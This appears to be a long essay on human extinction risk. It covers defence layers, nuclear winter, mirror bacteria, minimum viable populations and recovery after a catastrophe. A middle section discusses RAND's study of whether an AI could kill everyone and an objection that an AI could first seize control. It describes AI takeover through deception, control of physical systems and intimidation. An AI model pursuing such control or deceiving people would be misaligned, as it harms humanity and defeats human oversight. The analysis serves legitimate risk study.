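Unprecedented events happen often and many do harm, but very few could cause human extinction. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg attribute this to three layers of defence that a hazard would have to get through.

Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. People tend to give up activities that hurt them, so a man-made hazard usually gets past prevention because a few people can cause it on their own, nobody has noticed the harm, or too many people would have to agree to stop. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, as quarantine sometimes does with an epidemic. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. People live all over the planet, and some spend months without outside contact or have several years of stored food.

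Response depends mainly on time, and resilience depends mainly on people living in separate places, so these two layers roughly match the two protections in the five-step argument. Prevention has no counterpart in that argument because it starts from disasters that people failed to prevent.

Let *c* be the probability that a hazard causes a catastrophe over some period, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. The probability of extinction from that hazard is

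*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Suppose an engineered disease has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The catastrophe has a 25 per cent chance of becoming global, and a global catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of leaving no survivors. Then *p*, the chance that the disease kills everyone, is 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Halving any of the three numbers halves *p*, but the effect of taking off one percentage point depends on which number it comes from.

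| Change | *c* | *g* | *e* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 25% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Halve *c* | 1% | 25% | 10% | 0.025% |
| Halve *g* | 2% | 12.5% | 10% | 0.025% |
| Halve *e* | 2% | 25% | 5% | 0.025% |
| Take one point off *g* | 2% | 24% | 10% | 0.048% |
| Take one point off *e* | 2% | 25% | 9% | 0.045% |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which probability they can halve the most times with their budget. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and nobody can do much to lower it, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. For most other hazards, the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out, so a large budget should be spread across all three.

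The formula can mislead when prevention stops some kinds of catastrophe but not others. Suppose half of the 2 per cent comes from laboratory accidents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction, and half from deliberate attacks, each with a 49 in 1,000 chance. The average is 25 in 1,000, which equals 0.25 × 0.1, so *p* is still 0.0005. If better laboratories then eliminated every accident, *c* would fall by half but *p* would fall by only 2 per cent, because nearly all the extinction risk came from the attacks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that they ignore interactions between layers, such as when travel restrictions slow both an epidemic and research on a treatment.

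Step 4 covers hazards for which *g* and *e* are both close to 1. For those, *p* almost equals *c*, and people have to rely on prevention.

### Five ways to reach the last survivors

A global catastrophe could cause human extinction by killing everyone directly or by leaving survivors who eventually die out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide these risks into five types: ubiquity, vector, agency, habitat and capability risks.

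A *ubiquity* risk is present everywhere that people could be. Examples include a gamma-ray burst, which is an intense flash of radiation from a distant star, and a deadly toxin that spreads throughout the atmosphere. The toxin would have to stay lethal after being diluted throughout the planet's air, and also get into sealed buildings and submarines. Bursts and exploding stars close enough to do serious damage are rare, perhaps one every 250 to 500 million years according to Adrian Melott and Brian Thomas (2011).

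A *vector* risk travels with people, as a pandemic does. To cause extinction directly, a disease would have to be extremely lethal, spread everywhere before people reacted, and reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples. No human disease has come close, but disease has wiped out other mammals. In 1899 ship rats arrived on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, and within about ten years both native rat species were extinct. Kelly Wyatt and colleagues (2008) found a parasite in native rats collected after the ship rats arrived, but not in earlier specimens. Those species lived on a single island, though, and the ship rats could go on carrying the parasite as the native rats died. A disease that infects only humans would have more trouble reaching the last of them, because fewer people would be left to carry it.

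In an *agency* risk, a group of people or a machine deliberately tries to reach everyone, and could work out in advance where survivors would hide. The eradication of smallpox gives some idea of the effort involved. From 1967 health workers searched for the remaining cases village by village, with the help of nearly every government, and ten years later they found the last natural one in Somalia. Anyone hunting the last humans would face people who, unlike a virus, deliberately hide and fight back, and would have to keep searching after the economy that supplied the search had collapsed.

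A *habitat* risk makes the environment unable to support people. A large asteroid could throw up enough dust to stop farming for years. The cold and dark would cause extinction only if they outlasted the food supply in every region, including places where people could still fish. Jean-Marc Salotti (2022) thinks some people would survive even an impact like the one 66 million years ago. An environmental change could also reduce births, but even if each generation were half the size of the last, people would have centuries to find the cause.

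A *capability* risk takes away something a society needs to survive in the long run. For example, a nuclear war might leave survivors who never regain advanced technology, and centuries later they might die in a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. For this to happen, the loss has to be permanent, which depends on whether the survivors could rebuild.

The boundary between direct and indirect extinction is blurred. A hazard that killed 99.9999 per cent of people would leave about 8,000 survivors, so any extinction that followed would, strictly speaking, be indirect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that such a hazard would still need a way to reach nearly everyone, and would face most of the same obstacles as one that killed everyone directly.

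### Striking everyone at the same time

These endings would unfold at very different speeds.

| Ending | Scenario | Time over which people come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | Gamma-ray burst | Seconds to minutes for the flash, years for damage to the ozone layer |
| Vector | Pandemic | Months or longer |
| Agency | Hostile group or machine | As long as the agent chooses and can manage |
| Habitat | Asteroid impact followed by crop failure | Hours for the blast, years for the famine |
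| Capability | Permanent collapse followed by another disaster | Centuries or more |

Only a ubiquity risk would by its nature strike everyone at the same time, and even a gamma-ray burst is a doubtful example. The Earth would shield people on the far side from the flash, and they would suffer mainly from the loss of ozone afterwards. In an impact winter, most of the world would lose sunlight at about the same time, but people would die at different times depending on how much food they had. An agent might be able to strike everyone at once, but only if it waited until it had the means.

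Under step 4, a hazard is too fast if it reaches everyone, or becomes unstoppable, before people can act, even if they die at different times. Suppose a disease would take 90 days to reach the last community. If doctors recognised it on day 10 and governments needed 20 days to close their borders, every place still free of it on day 30 could protect itself. If the disease spread at the same speed but caused no symptoms for 100 days, it would reach everyone before anyone knew about it.

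Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly argue that, with automated systems, what counts as fast depends on how quickly people can respond, and technology can speed up the response as well as the threat. They also note that some disasters escalate in very few steps. For example, a handful of people in a chain of command could start a nuclear war, leaving everyone else few chances to intervene.

### Nuclear winter and food

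If the nuclear winter models are right, a nuclear war would kill most of its victims far from any explosion. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people each country could feed in the second year after a war. They used a climate model to calculate how soot from burning cities would change temperature, rain and sunlight, then fed the results into models of crops and ocean fisheries. They assumed people had eaten all stored food in the first year and countries had stopped trading food. In the scenario below, people also eat half of the grain that normally goes to livestock, and each country feeds as many people as it can and gives no food to the rest of its people.

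| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads used on cities | Killed directly | Without food in year two | With food in year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 5.8 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

The last column shows the 2010 population of the countries studied, 6.7 billion, minus the people without food. The three smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, and the largest is between Russia on one side and the United States and its allies on the other. In that war, hunger threatens about 15 times as many people as the explosions kill. Farmland cools by up to 15°C within two years, and crops provide about 90 per cent fewer calories three to four years after the war. Australia and New Zealand do much better than most countries,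 though Xia and colleagues expect refugees to head there.

The model therefore describes an enormous famine that 1.4 billion people survive, which is far from extinction. That number is not a forecast, because Xia and colleagues left out factors that would change it. Shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet light would make the famine worse. Farmers switching to hardier crops and people making food without sunlight would make it less severe.

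Scientists disagree more fundamentally about the soot. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated a regional nuclear war and found that little of its soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years. Alan Robock, who also worked on the 2022 famine study, and others replied that the simulated area had too little to burn. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes the field as divided.

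The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, found that uncertainty builds up at each stage, from the choice of targets to the fires, smoke, climate, crops and people's reactions. The review committee knew least about the fires and human behaviour, because scientists have poor data on how much there is to burn in a modern city and nobody knows how well firefighters could work after the explosions. Its largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the largest war in Xia and colleagues' study. The committee also thought a country would probably use about half of its arsenal, whereas some earlier studies had assumed all of it. When the review was released, the committee urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's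 *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

That is good advice for estimating the effects of a typical nuclear war, but extinction would be an extreme case, so assessing that risk still requires studying extreme scenarios. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not consider radioactive fallout, so its review neither confirms nor replaces the estimate of 5 billion deaths.

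Newer work on crops still predicts severe losses if the soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Yuning Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated global maize production and found that it would fall by about 7 per cent after a small regional war and about 80 per cent after the largest war they considered. Damage to the ozone layer could cut production by another 7 per cent several years later. Farmers could recover part of the loss by planting varieties that ripen quickly in the cold, but a war might destroy the factories and transport that supply the seed.

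The National Academies committee warned that sudden cooling would give society little opportunity to adapt, unlike gradual global warming. The famine would still unfold more slowly than the war, so people would have months to slaughter livestock, ration grain and plant different crops. Their success would depend heavily on what they had prepared beforehand. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on foods that could make up for failed harvests and recommends small field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions. Until someone runs such trials, estimates of how many people these foods could save will rest largely on calculation.

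Nuclear winter is good evidence that a hazard can harm people everywhere without reaching them directly. It is weaker evidence for step 4, because in the models many people still have food and some time to act.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, are a stronger candidate for a hazard that reaches everyone. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

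In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed they would be safe. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have the same difficulty. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

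If they are right, several obstacles to a pandemic would matter less. A human disease needs people to carry it, so an island can keep it out by closing its port. Bacteria that live in soil and water could arrive with wind, animals or ocean currents, and the islanders might not be able to stop them. The bacteria could also kill the crops and livestock that isolated communities depend on. The danger would combine features of ubiquity and habitat risks.

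The case has serious gaps. Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, and Adamala and colleagues thought it would take at least another decade. A mirror bacterium could not use much of the food that ordinary bacteria live on, and it might grow too slowly to compete with them. Some drugs might work against it, at least in people, though treating whole forests and farms would be much harder. The evidence on immunity comes from mirror versions of single molecules, which provoke weak immune responses in animals, and a whole bacterium could behave differently. Making one would be the most direct way to find out, but Adamala and colleagues want to prevent that experiment.

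Their warning has had some effect. Adamala stopped her own work towards a mirror cell. In February 2025, at a meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference on DNA research, many participants supported a call not to create mirror life, and scientists met in Paris that June to discuss how to prevent it. Scientists have found it harder to agree on which steps towards mirror life to restrict, because mirror molecules on their own are harmless and could make long-lasting medicines. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes such molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror bacteria are a long way off and that fear of them should not block useful research. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that there was still no international plan to deal with the danger.

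In the formula, *g* and *e* might both be high for mirror bacteria, but *c* is zero as long as nobody makes one. People can avoid this danger by not doing the experiment, whereas an asteroid can strike without any human action. The scientists also recognised the danger before any accident had happened, much as the physicists of 1945 checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

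In May 2025 the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the study that Michael Vermeer described in Scientific American. He and his colleagues tested their hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for an AI to kill them all. They asked whether an AI could do it, not whether it would try, and they counted only complete extinction, so a collapse with survivors would not refute the hypothesis.

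RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland, and burning the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. That comparison doesn't rule out extinction, because less ash might still starve everyone. But some people also survive in Xia and colleagues' famine model, which supports RAND's conclusion.

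Pathogens gave the researchers more trouble. Vermeer's figure of about 800,000 survivors from a disease that is 99.99 per cent lethal assumes that everyone catches it. People can also survive by never catching the disease, and then its lethality does not matter to them. If a share *i* of the population *N* caught it and a share *k* of those people died, the number of survivors would be

*N*(1 − *i*) + *Ni*(1 − *k*).

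If the disease infects everyone (*i* = 100 per cent) and kills 99.99 per cent of those infected (*k* = 99.99 per cent), the survivors are the 800,000 people who recovered, scattered among the dead. If the two figures are swapped, there are again 800,000 survivors, but the disease never reached them. Many of them would live together in isolated communities with their families, tools and food supplies intact, so their prospects would be much better.

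The RAND team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be nearly 100 per cent lethal. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to reach isolated communities after the pandemic had killed the people who ran its power stations and data centres, so it would need machines that could work without human maintenance. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion that the team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.

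A hostile actor might also combine several methods. If two hazards each missed 1 person in 10,000, independently of each other, only about 80 people in the world would escape both. But real hazards would probably tend to miss the same people. A remote island, for example, could be both hard to infect and an unlikely target in a war.

The third case was deliberate geoengineering, heating the planet by releasing industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. RAND called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the researchers could not see what an AI would contribute to it. One obstacle would be keeping the releases secret. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of a banned ozone-destroying gas than it should have, others traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The RAND scenario would require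 far more gas, so people would probably notice. They would then have time to stop further releases, but the gases already in the air could last for centuries or longer, and nobody has a practical way to remove them on that scale.

In all three cases, the RAND researchers concluded that extinction was not plausible unless some actor intended it, and that even then the actor would face major obstacles. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without them. Vermeer thinks developers could create such an AI unintentionally, so the AI might intend extinction even if its developers did not.

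The finding also covers only the three cases RAND studied. An asteroid impact requires no human intent, and if the worst fears about mirror bacteria are right, an accidental release could be enough. The finding is more convincing for nuclear weapons and ordinary pathogens, because some communities are so hard to reach that these hazards would probably miss them unless someone deliberately tried to reach them.

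### An actor already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these dangers, objected that RAND had studied the wrong problem. It argued that an AI much more intelligent than people might use a method the researchers had not thought of. More importantly, the AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

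Conquerors usually win by convincing people that resistance is hopeless. The organisation's example is the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940. The country had about 9 million people and surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. This excludes some 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting, but including them would not change the point.

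Most Dutch people survived the occupation that followed the surrender, but the occupiers used their control to deport and murder about three quarters of the country's Jews. Control made this much easier because officials had registers of names and addresses and could order people to report for transport. The occupation ended after five years because Allied armies came from outside. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside force to intervene.

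This objection weakens RAND's conclusion about how hard extinction would be, since several of the obstacles RAND identified matter less to an AI that already controls the police, the factories and the power supply. Such an AI could make people build the machines that would later replace them. But most of the difficulty would then come earlier, because the AI would first have to gain and keep that control. One commenter on the reply complained that it changed the subject from extinction to loss of control. The objection also includes no reason why an AI in control would want everyone dead. An AI might harm people out of indifference, for example by changing the environment for its own purposes, but then the outcome would depend on what it wanted to build.

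Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when people in the industry estimate the probability of "doom" from AI, some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. RAND considered only extinction, the narrowest of these outcomes. Someone could accept its findings and still think a permanent loss of control was likely, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

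The possibility of an actor that is in no hurry also affects step 4, which assumes that a hazard has to be fast because slower hazards leave people time to adapt. People under the control of a hostile power might have decades and still be unable to adapt, as in the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Step 4 would be more accurate if it referred to hazards that reach everyone before people can act or while something prevents them from acting.

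RAND's researchers, quoted in The Sociable, also warn that the survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

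## Recovery after a global catastrophe

A catastrophe that affected everyone and killed most people would leave some chance of recovery, meaning the return of either a large population or a complex society. Survivors would need a minimum number of people to avoid dying out, and many more to maintain specialised skills and trade. Rebuilding industry would also take fuel, metal, a climate that supports farming and the freedom to use them. A thousand farmers on a fertile island might have descendants for thousands of years who never rebuild industry.

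### The smallest population that can last

In conservation biology, a *minimum viable population* is the smallest population with a good chance of surviving. Its size depends on the chance of survival required and the period considered. Mark Shaffer, who helped establish the idea in 1981, suggested a 99 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. A 90 per cent chance over a century would require a much smaller population.

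Part of the danger is genetic. In a small population, relatives have children together more often, and some gene variants disappear because by chance nobody passes them on. If the population stays the same size, the share of its original genetic variety left after *t* generations is

(1 − 1/(2*N*e))ᵗ.

Here *N*e is the effective population size, roughly the number of people contributing equally to the next generation. It is usually well below the number alive, because some people are too young or too old to have children and others never have any.

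| Effective size | Variety left after 10 generations | Variety left after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | 90% |

A fast-growing population loses much less than this because it does not stay small for long. Accidents can matter more than genes, since a run of bad harvests, an epidemic or a generation with few girls can wipe out a small group that is genetically healthy. Lochran Traill and colleagues (2007) collected published estimates of the minimum viable population for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals.

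The best-known estimates of how few people can sustain a human population come from plans for multi-generation spaceships. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel*, simulated a voyage of 6,300 years and found that a crew of 98 always survived. But the simulated crew obeyed strict rules about who could have children, with whom and how many, and someone reviewed the population every year. When the voyage began with 25 couples and a complete ban on inbreeding, the crew died out in about half the simulations.

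In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, Smith (2014) recommended 40,000 people for a voyage of only five generations, allowing for some inbreeding and at least one severe disaster. Euronews (2018) gives his bare minimum as 14,000 and quotes his objection that a purely genetic minimum leaves out "real-world concerns". Marin told Euronews that 98 survivors of a catastrophe on Earth could also rebuild the population. They would have to be living together and young enough to have children, and it is unclear who would enforce a breeding plan. Smith's figure of 40,000 is a better guide to recovery after a catastrophe because it allows for disasters, but he chose it to be safe, so a smaller group might well survive.

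Luisa Rodriguez, whose research was funded by the Forethought Foundation, uses 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, as the minimum population for recovery. She adds that a smaller group would not necessarily die out, and gives the example of today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their numbers have grown rapidly despite high rates of several inherited diseases. However, those 350 people lived among much larger populations and could trade with them.

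An isolated population can also grow from very few founders. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific with six Polynesian men and about a dozen women. Ten years later, murder, accident and illness had left only one of the men alive, but by 1856 there were nearly 200 islanders. Marianne Dehasque and colleagues (2024) found from ancient DNA that at most eight woolly mammoths founded the population on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, about 10,000 years ago. It grew to a few hundred and lasted 6,000 years, then died out quite suddenly for unknown reasons. Starting with so few animals did not prevent recovery, but a population of a few hundred on one island had no reserve elsewhere when something went wrong.

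### A claimed bottleneck 900,000 years ago

Human ancestors may have lived near this lower limit for more than 100,000 years. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that human ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago.

Their method, FitCoal, starts by counting how many mutations appear in just one of the sampled genomes, how many appear in two, and so on. These counts depend on how quickly family lines merge as researchers trace them back in time. In a population of *N* breeding individuals, two copies of a gene have a 1 in 2*N* chance of coming from the same copy one generation earlier. For 1,280 individuals that is 1 in 2,560. At 24 years per generation, the bottleneck would have lasted about 4,875 generations, so the chance that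 two separate lines stayed separate throughout is

(1 − 1/2,560)^4,875 ≈ 0.15.

About 85 per cent of pairs would therefore have merged, compared with about 11 per cent with 20,000 breeding individuals. A bottleneck this severe should be clearly detectable in people's genomes today.

However, other histories can produce almost the same counts. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed one such history, with a mild decline and no crash. They simulated genomes under this history and analysed them with three methods. Two roughly recovered the true history, but the third, FitCoal, produced a sharp bottleneck that had never happened, even though the researchers had supplied the exact expected counts, free of random noise.

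Deng and colleagues also question why the bottleneck appeared in African populations but not in others. Non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should have affected the ancestors of both. Popular Archaeology reports that Hu's team did find a weak signal in all 40 non-African populations. In *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) found that the bottleneck model fits the genetic data worse than a model without a bottleneck.

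The fossil evidence is also disputed. Hu and colleagues think the bottleneck matches a gap in the African and Eurasian fossil record. But Chris Stringer says in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that he would expect more of a gap everywhere if the changing climate had hit people hard worldwide.

A small ancestral group would not imply that all humans nearly died out. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* proposes that people today descend from two ancient populations that separated and later mixed, and that one went through a sharp bottleneck after the split while the other still existed. The number of "breeding individuals" is an effective population size, and real populations are often much larger, as the geneticist Aaron Ragsdale points out in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very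 Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*.

The claimed population bottleneck among human ancestors is poor evidence that about a thousand people would be enough for humanity to recover. Even if the bottleneck happened, those ancestors already knew how to live by foraging, and most survivors of a modern catastrophe would lack that knowledge.

### How long regrowth would take

If a population grows by a share *g* each year, the time it takes to grow from *N*₀ to *N* is

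*t* = log(*N* / *N*₀) / log(1 + *g*).

Starting from 1,000 people, growth of 1 per cent a year would take about 1,600 years to reach 8 billion.

| Growth per year | Years from 1,000 people to 8 billion | Years from 800,000 people to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15,900 | 9,200 |
| 0.5% | 3,200 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 930 |
| 2% | 800 | 470 |

Recovery time depends more on the population's growth rate than on the number of survivors. At 1 per cent growth a year, starting with 800 times as many people shortens recovery by only about 670 years.

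No large population has grown at a steady 1 per cent a year for 1,600 years. The world had perhaps 5 million people 12,000 years ago and about a billion in 1800, so its population grew by an average of less than 0.05 per cent a year. Growth passed 2 per cent only in the 1960s, with the help of modern medicine and farming.

Recurring disasters can greatly slow population growth. Suppose a population grows by 1 per cent a year for 49 years, then loses 30 per cent of its people in the fiftieth. It ends the 50 years only 14 per cent larger. If this cycle repeated, the population would take about 6,100 years to grow from 1,000 people to 8 billion. If each disaster killed 40 per cent instead, the population would shrink by about 2 per cent every 50 years and eventually die out.

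Food supply also limits population growth. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth could feed around 10 million hunter-gatherers, or as many as 3 billion people living mostly on plants from advanced subsistence farming. Feeding 8 billion would almost certainly require industrial fertiliser. The population could therefore recover only partially unless complex society recovered too.

### From collapse to extinction

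Survivors would have to get through the first years before they could multiply. Rodriguez estimates how likely a civilisational collapse is to end in human extinction within about a generation. She defines collapse as the failure of food, water, power, transport and government almost everywhere for more than six months.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
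|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Worse cooling, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Much of Rodriguez's optimism comes from what she calls the grace period, when survivors could live on food from shops, warehouses and grain stores while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Stocks that would feed billions of people for about a year at most could feed hundreds of millions for up to a decade. A population of 800,000 would have more than it could eat before the food spoiled. She expects violent competition over supplies until the population falls to a size the supplies can support. Sociologists such as Quarantelli have found that people mostly cooperate after disasters,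 but Rodriguez points out that victims of ordinary disasters expect help to arrive.

Survivors of a global catastrophe could die for lack of survival skills, as some explorers have. Sir John Franklin's expedition of more than 100 men died in the Arctic in the 1840s, in a region where Inuit families knew how to live. Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people found plenty to eat. Rodriguez found almost all the knowledge that could have saved such explorers in a popular survival handbook. Reading about a technique is different from mastering it while hungry, but she also estimates that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. If only a small fraction of them survived and kept their land, the population would be far above any minimum needed for recovery.

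Rodriguez's calculations treat groups of survivors as independent. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing every group would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This uses the *p*ⁿ formula for separate places, so it leaves out shared causes such as a long worldwide failure of harvests. She acknowledges that her figures are too low if the groups' fates are linked. She worries most about all the survivors ending up in one region, such as part of Australia.

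If 800,000 people survived, they would also have to find one another. Rodriguez calculates that if they were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. For bands of 100, the area would be about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. People would tend to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and some could use radios or cars for the first few years. But Rodriguez leaves oceans and mountains out of the calculation and assumes that people want to meet. After a deadly epidemic, they might avoid strangers for years.

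Rodriguez says she spent about an hour on this topic. Her essay is a careful first estimate based on rough arithmetic and interviews. It provides much weaker support for any precise threshold than for the claim that killing 90 per cent of people would probably not lead directly to extinction.

### Keeping skills alive

A population can survive for thousands of years and still lose skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 Tasmanians lived there, and they had stopped making bone tools and catching most kinds of fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that their population was too small to maintain difficult skills, because most learners do a little worse than their teacher and a small population has fewer exceptional learners to make up for this. Other researchers think the Tasmanians gave up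 these practices because they had better uses for their time, such as hunting seals.

Industrial societies have far more skills to lose. If one person in 100,000 knows how to do a certain job, 800,000 random survivors would include about eight such people, probably on different continents. With only 8,000 survivors, there would be a 92 per cent chance that none of them knew how to do it. Many jobs also need several kinds of specialist, along with suppliers and customers. A surgeon without anaesthetics or sterile instruments could do little of what surgeons do now.

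Books would help survivors relearn a skill even after everyone who practised it had died. Survivors would know, for example, that bacteria cause disease, which Ragusa's council did not. But they would have to keep teaching children to read, and the books would have to last until they had enough spare food to support people who didn't farm. A few thousand people might know for many generations that electricity is useful before they could do much with it.

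### The dispute over rebuilding industry

Rodriguez's essay does not address whether survivors would ever regain modern technology. She is hopeful about this too in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. She suggests that as few as 300 people could restore the population, and recommends preserving knowledge and resources for survivors.

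The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover even if 99 per cent of people died, which would leave about 80 million. The survivors would have tools, buildings and libraries, as well as crops that earlier farmers took thousands of years to breed. People also invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so it was probably not a fluke.

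It is harder to predict whether survivors would rebuild industry, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. It began in Britain and spread before any other region had industrialized independently, so nobody can tell whether another region would have, or how soon. A recovery that took several thousand years would still count, though, since an existential catastrophe has to be permanent.

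MacAskill's main worry about recovery is fuel, which Bostrom also raised in 2002. People have already used much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. In 1859 Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania at a depth of about 21 metres, whereas some wells now start beneath two kilometres of water. Some thick seams of coal still lie near the surface, and MacAskill argues for leaving them in the ground, partly so that survivors could use them. Bostrom adds that good records of past technology could make rebuilding easier, and he considers a permanent failure to rebuild much less likely than a sudden extinction.

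Metals are less of a problem, because using them does not destroy them. Survivors could cut steel from ruined buildings instead of mining ore. They could also replace some coal with charcoal, as part of Brazil's steel industry does today, and power machines with water.

However, wood takes up a lot of land. Britain mined about 15 million tonnes of coal in 1800. Wood has roughly half as much energy per tonne, and a hectare of managed woodland might yield 5 tonnes a year. Replacing the coal would have taken about 6 million hectares of woodland, or 40 per cent of England and Wales. A small population would have land to spare, so industry without coal seems possible, but it would probably grow more slowly and stay smaller.

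Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, is more pessimistic. In a 2019 essay for BBC Future, he compares civilisation to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb, so a fall from high up is fatal. When ancient states collapsed, most people were farmers and could go on farming. Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many became healthier once they had no rulers to support. Today most people rely on distant strangers for food, water and medicine, and a collapsing state might own nuclear weapons. He concludes that any collapse now risks being permanent.

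Haydn Belfield, in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), also stresses the weapons that would remain after a collapse. He warns against taking recovery for granted, which is a weaker claim than that recovery is unlikely. MacAskill could accept this warning and still think recovery is likely.

The disagreement is partly about conditions after the collapse. If the survivors were at peace, they could spend centuries relearning old skills, and a shortage of coal would only slow them down. If some governments survived with their arsenals, rivals might repeatedly destroy each other's progress. Rodriguez doubts that people who could barely feed themselves would manage to use nuclear weapons, though she is unsure. Her doubt applies less to a partial collapse in which one army still had fuel, missiles and trained crews.

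Past recoveries do not settle whether humanity would recover from a global catastrophe, because people outside the affected areas contributed to them. The city of Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants in the second century and only tens of thousands in the early Middle Ages, and it did not pass a million again until the 1930s. Meanwhile, scholars in Constantinople and Baghdad preserved and extended Greek learning that western Europeans later took up. Hiroshima regained its pre-war population by the late 1950s with help from the rest of Japan.

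On the whole, the evidence that a few million survivors could keep the species going is stronger than the evidence that they could rebuild industry. The case for rebuilding industry depends on one historical example, and on peace and resources that nobody can guarantee.

### Shelters, submarines and islands

People could improve their chances of recovery by preparing a refuge where a group could outlive a global catastrophe. In 2015 the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed "isolated, self-sufficient, and continuously manned underground refuges" (quoted in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues). People would live there in shifts, because a sudden hazard might leave nobody time to get in. People who rushed to an empty shelter might also bring in a disease that had spread before anyone had symptoms. A refuge that was always occupied could protect the people inside even from a hazard nobody had foreseen.

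Stocking an underground refuge with food would be easier than supplying it with clean air, water and power without outside help, or finding people willing to live there. A hundred people eating 2,100 kilocalories a day would need about 220 tonnes of grain for ten years, which would fit into about ten shipping containers, though they would need other foods to stay healthy. Every change of shift could let in an infection, so new arrivals would need a long quarantine.

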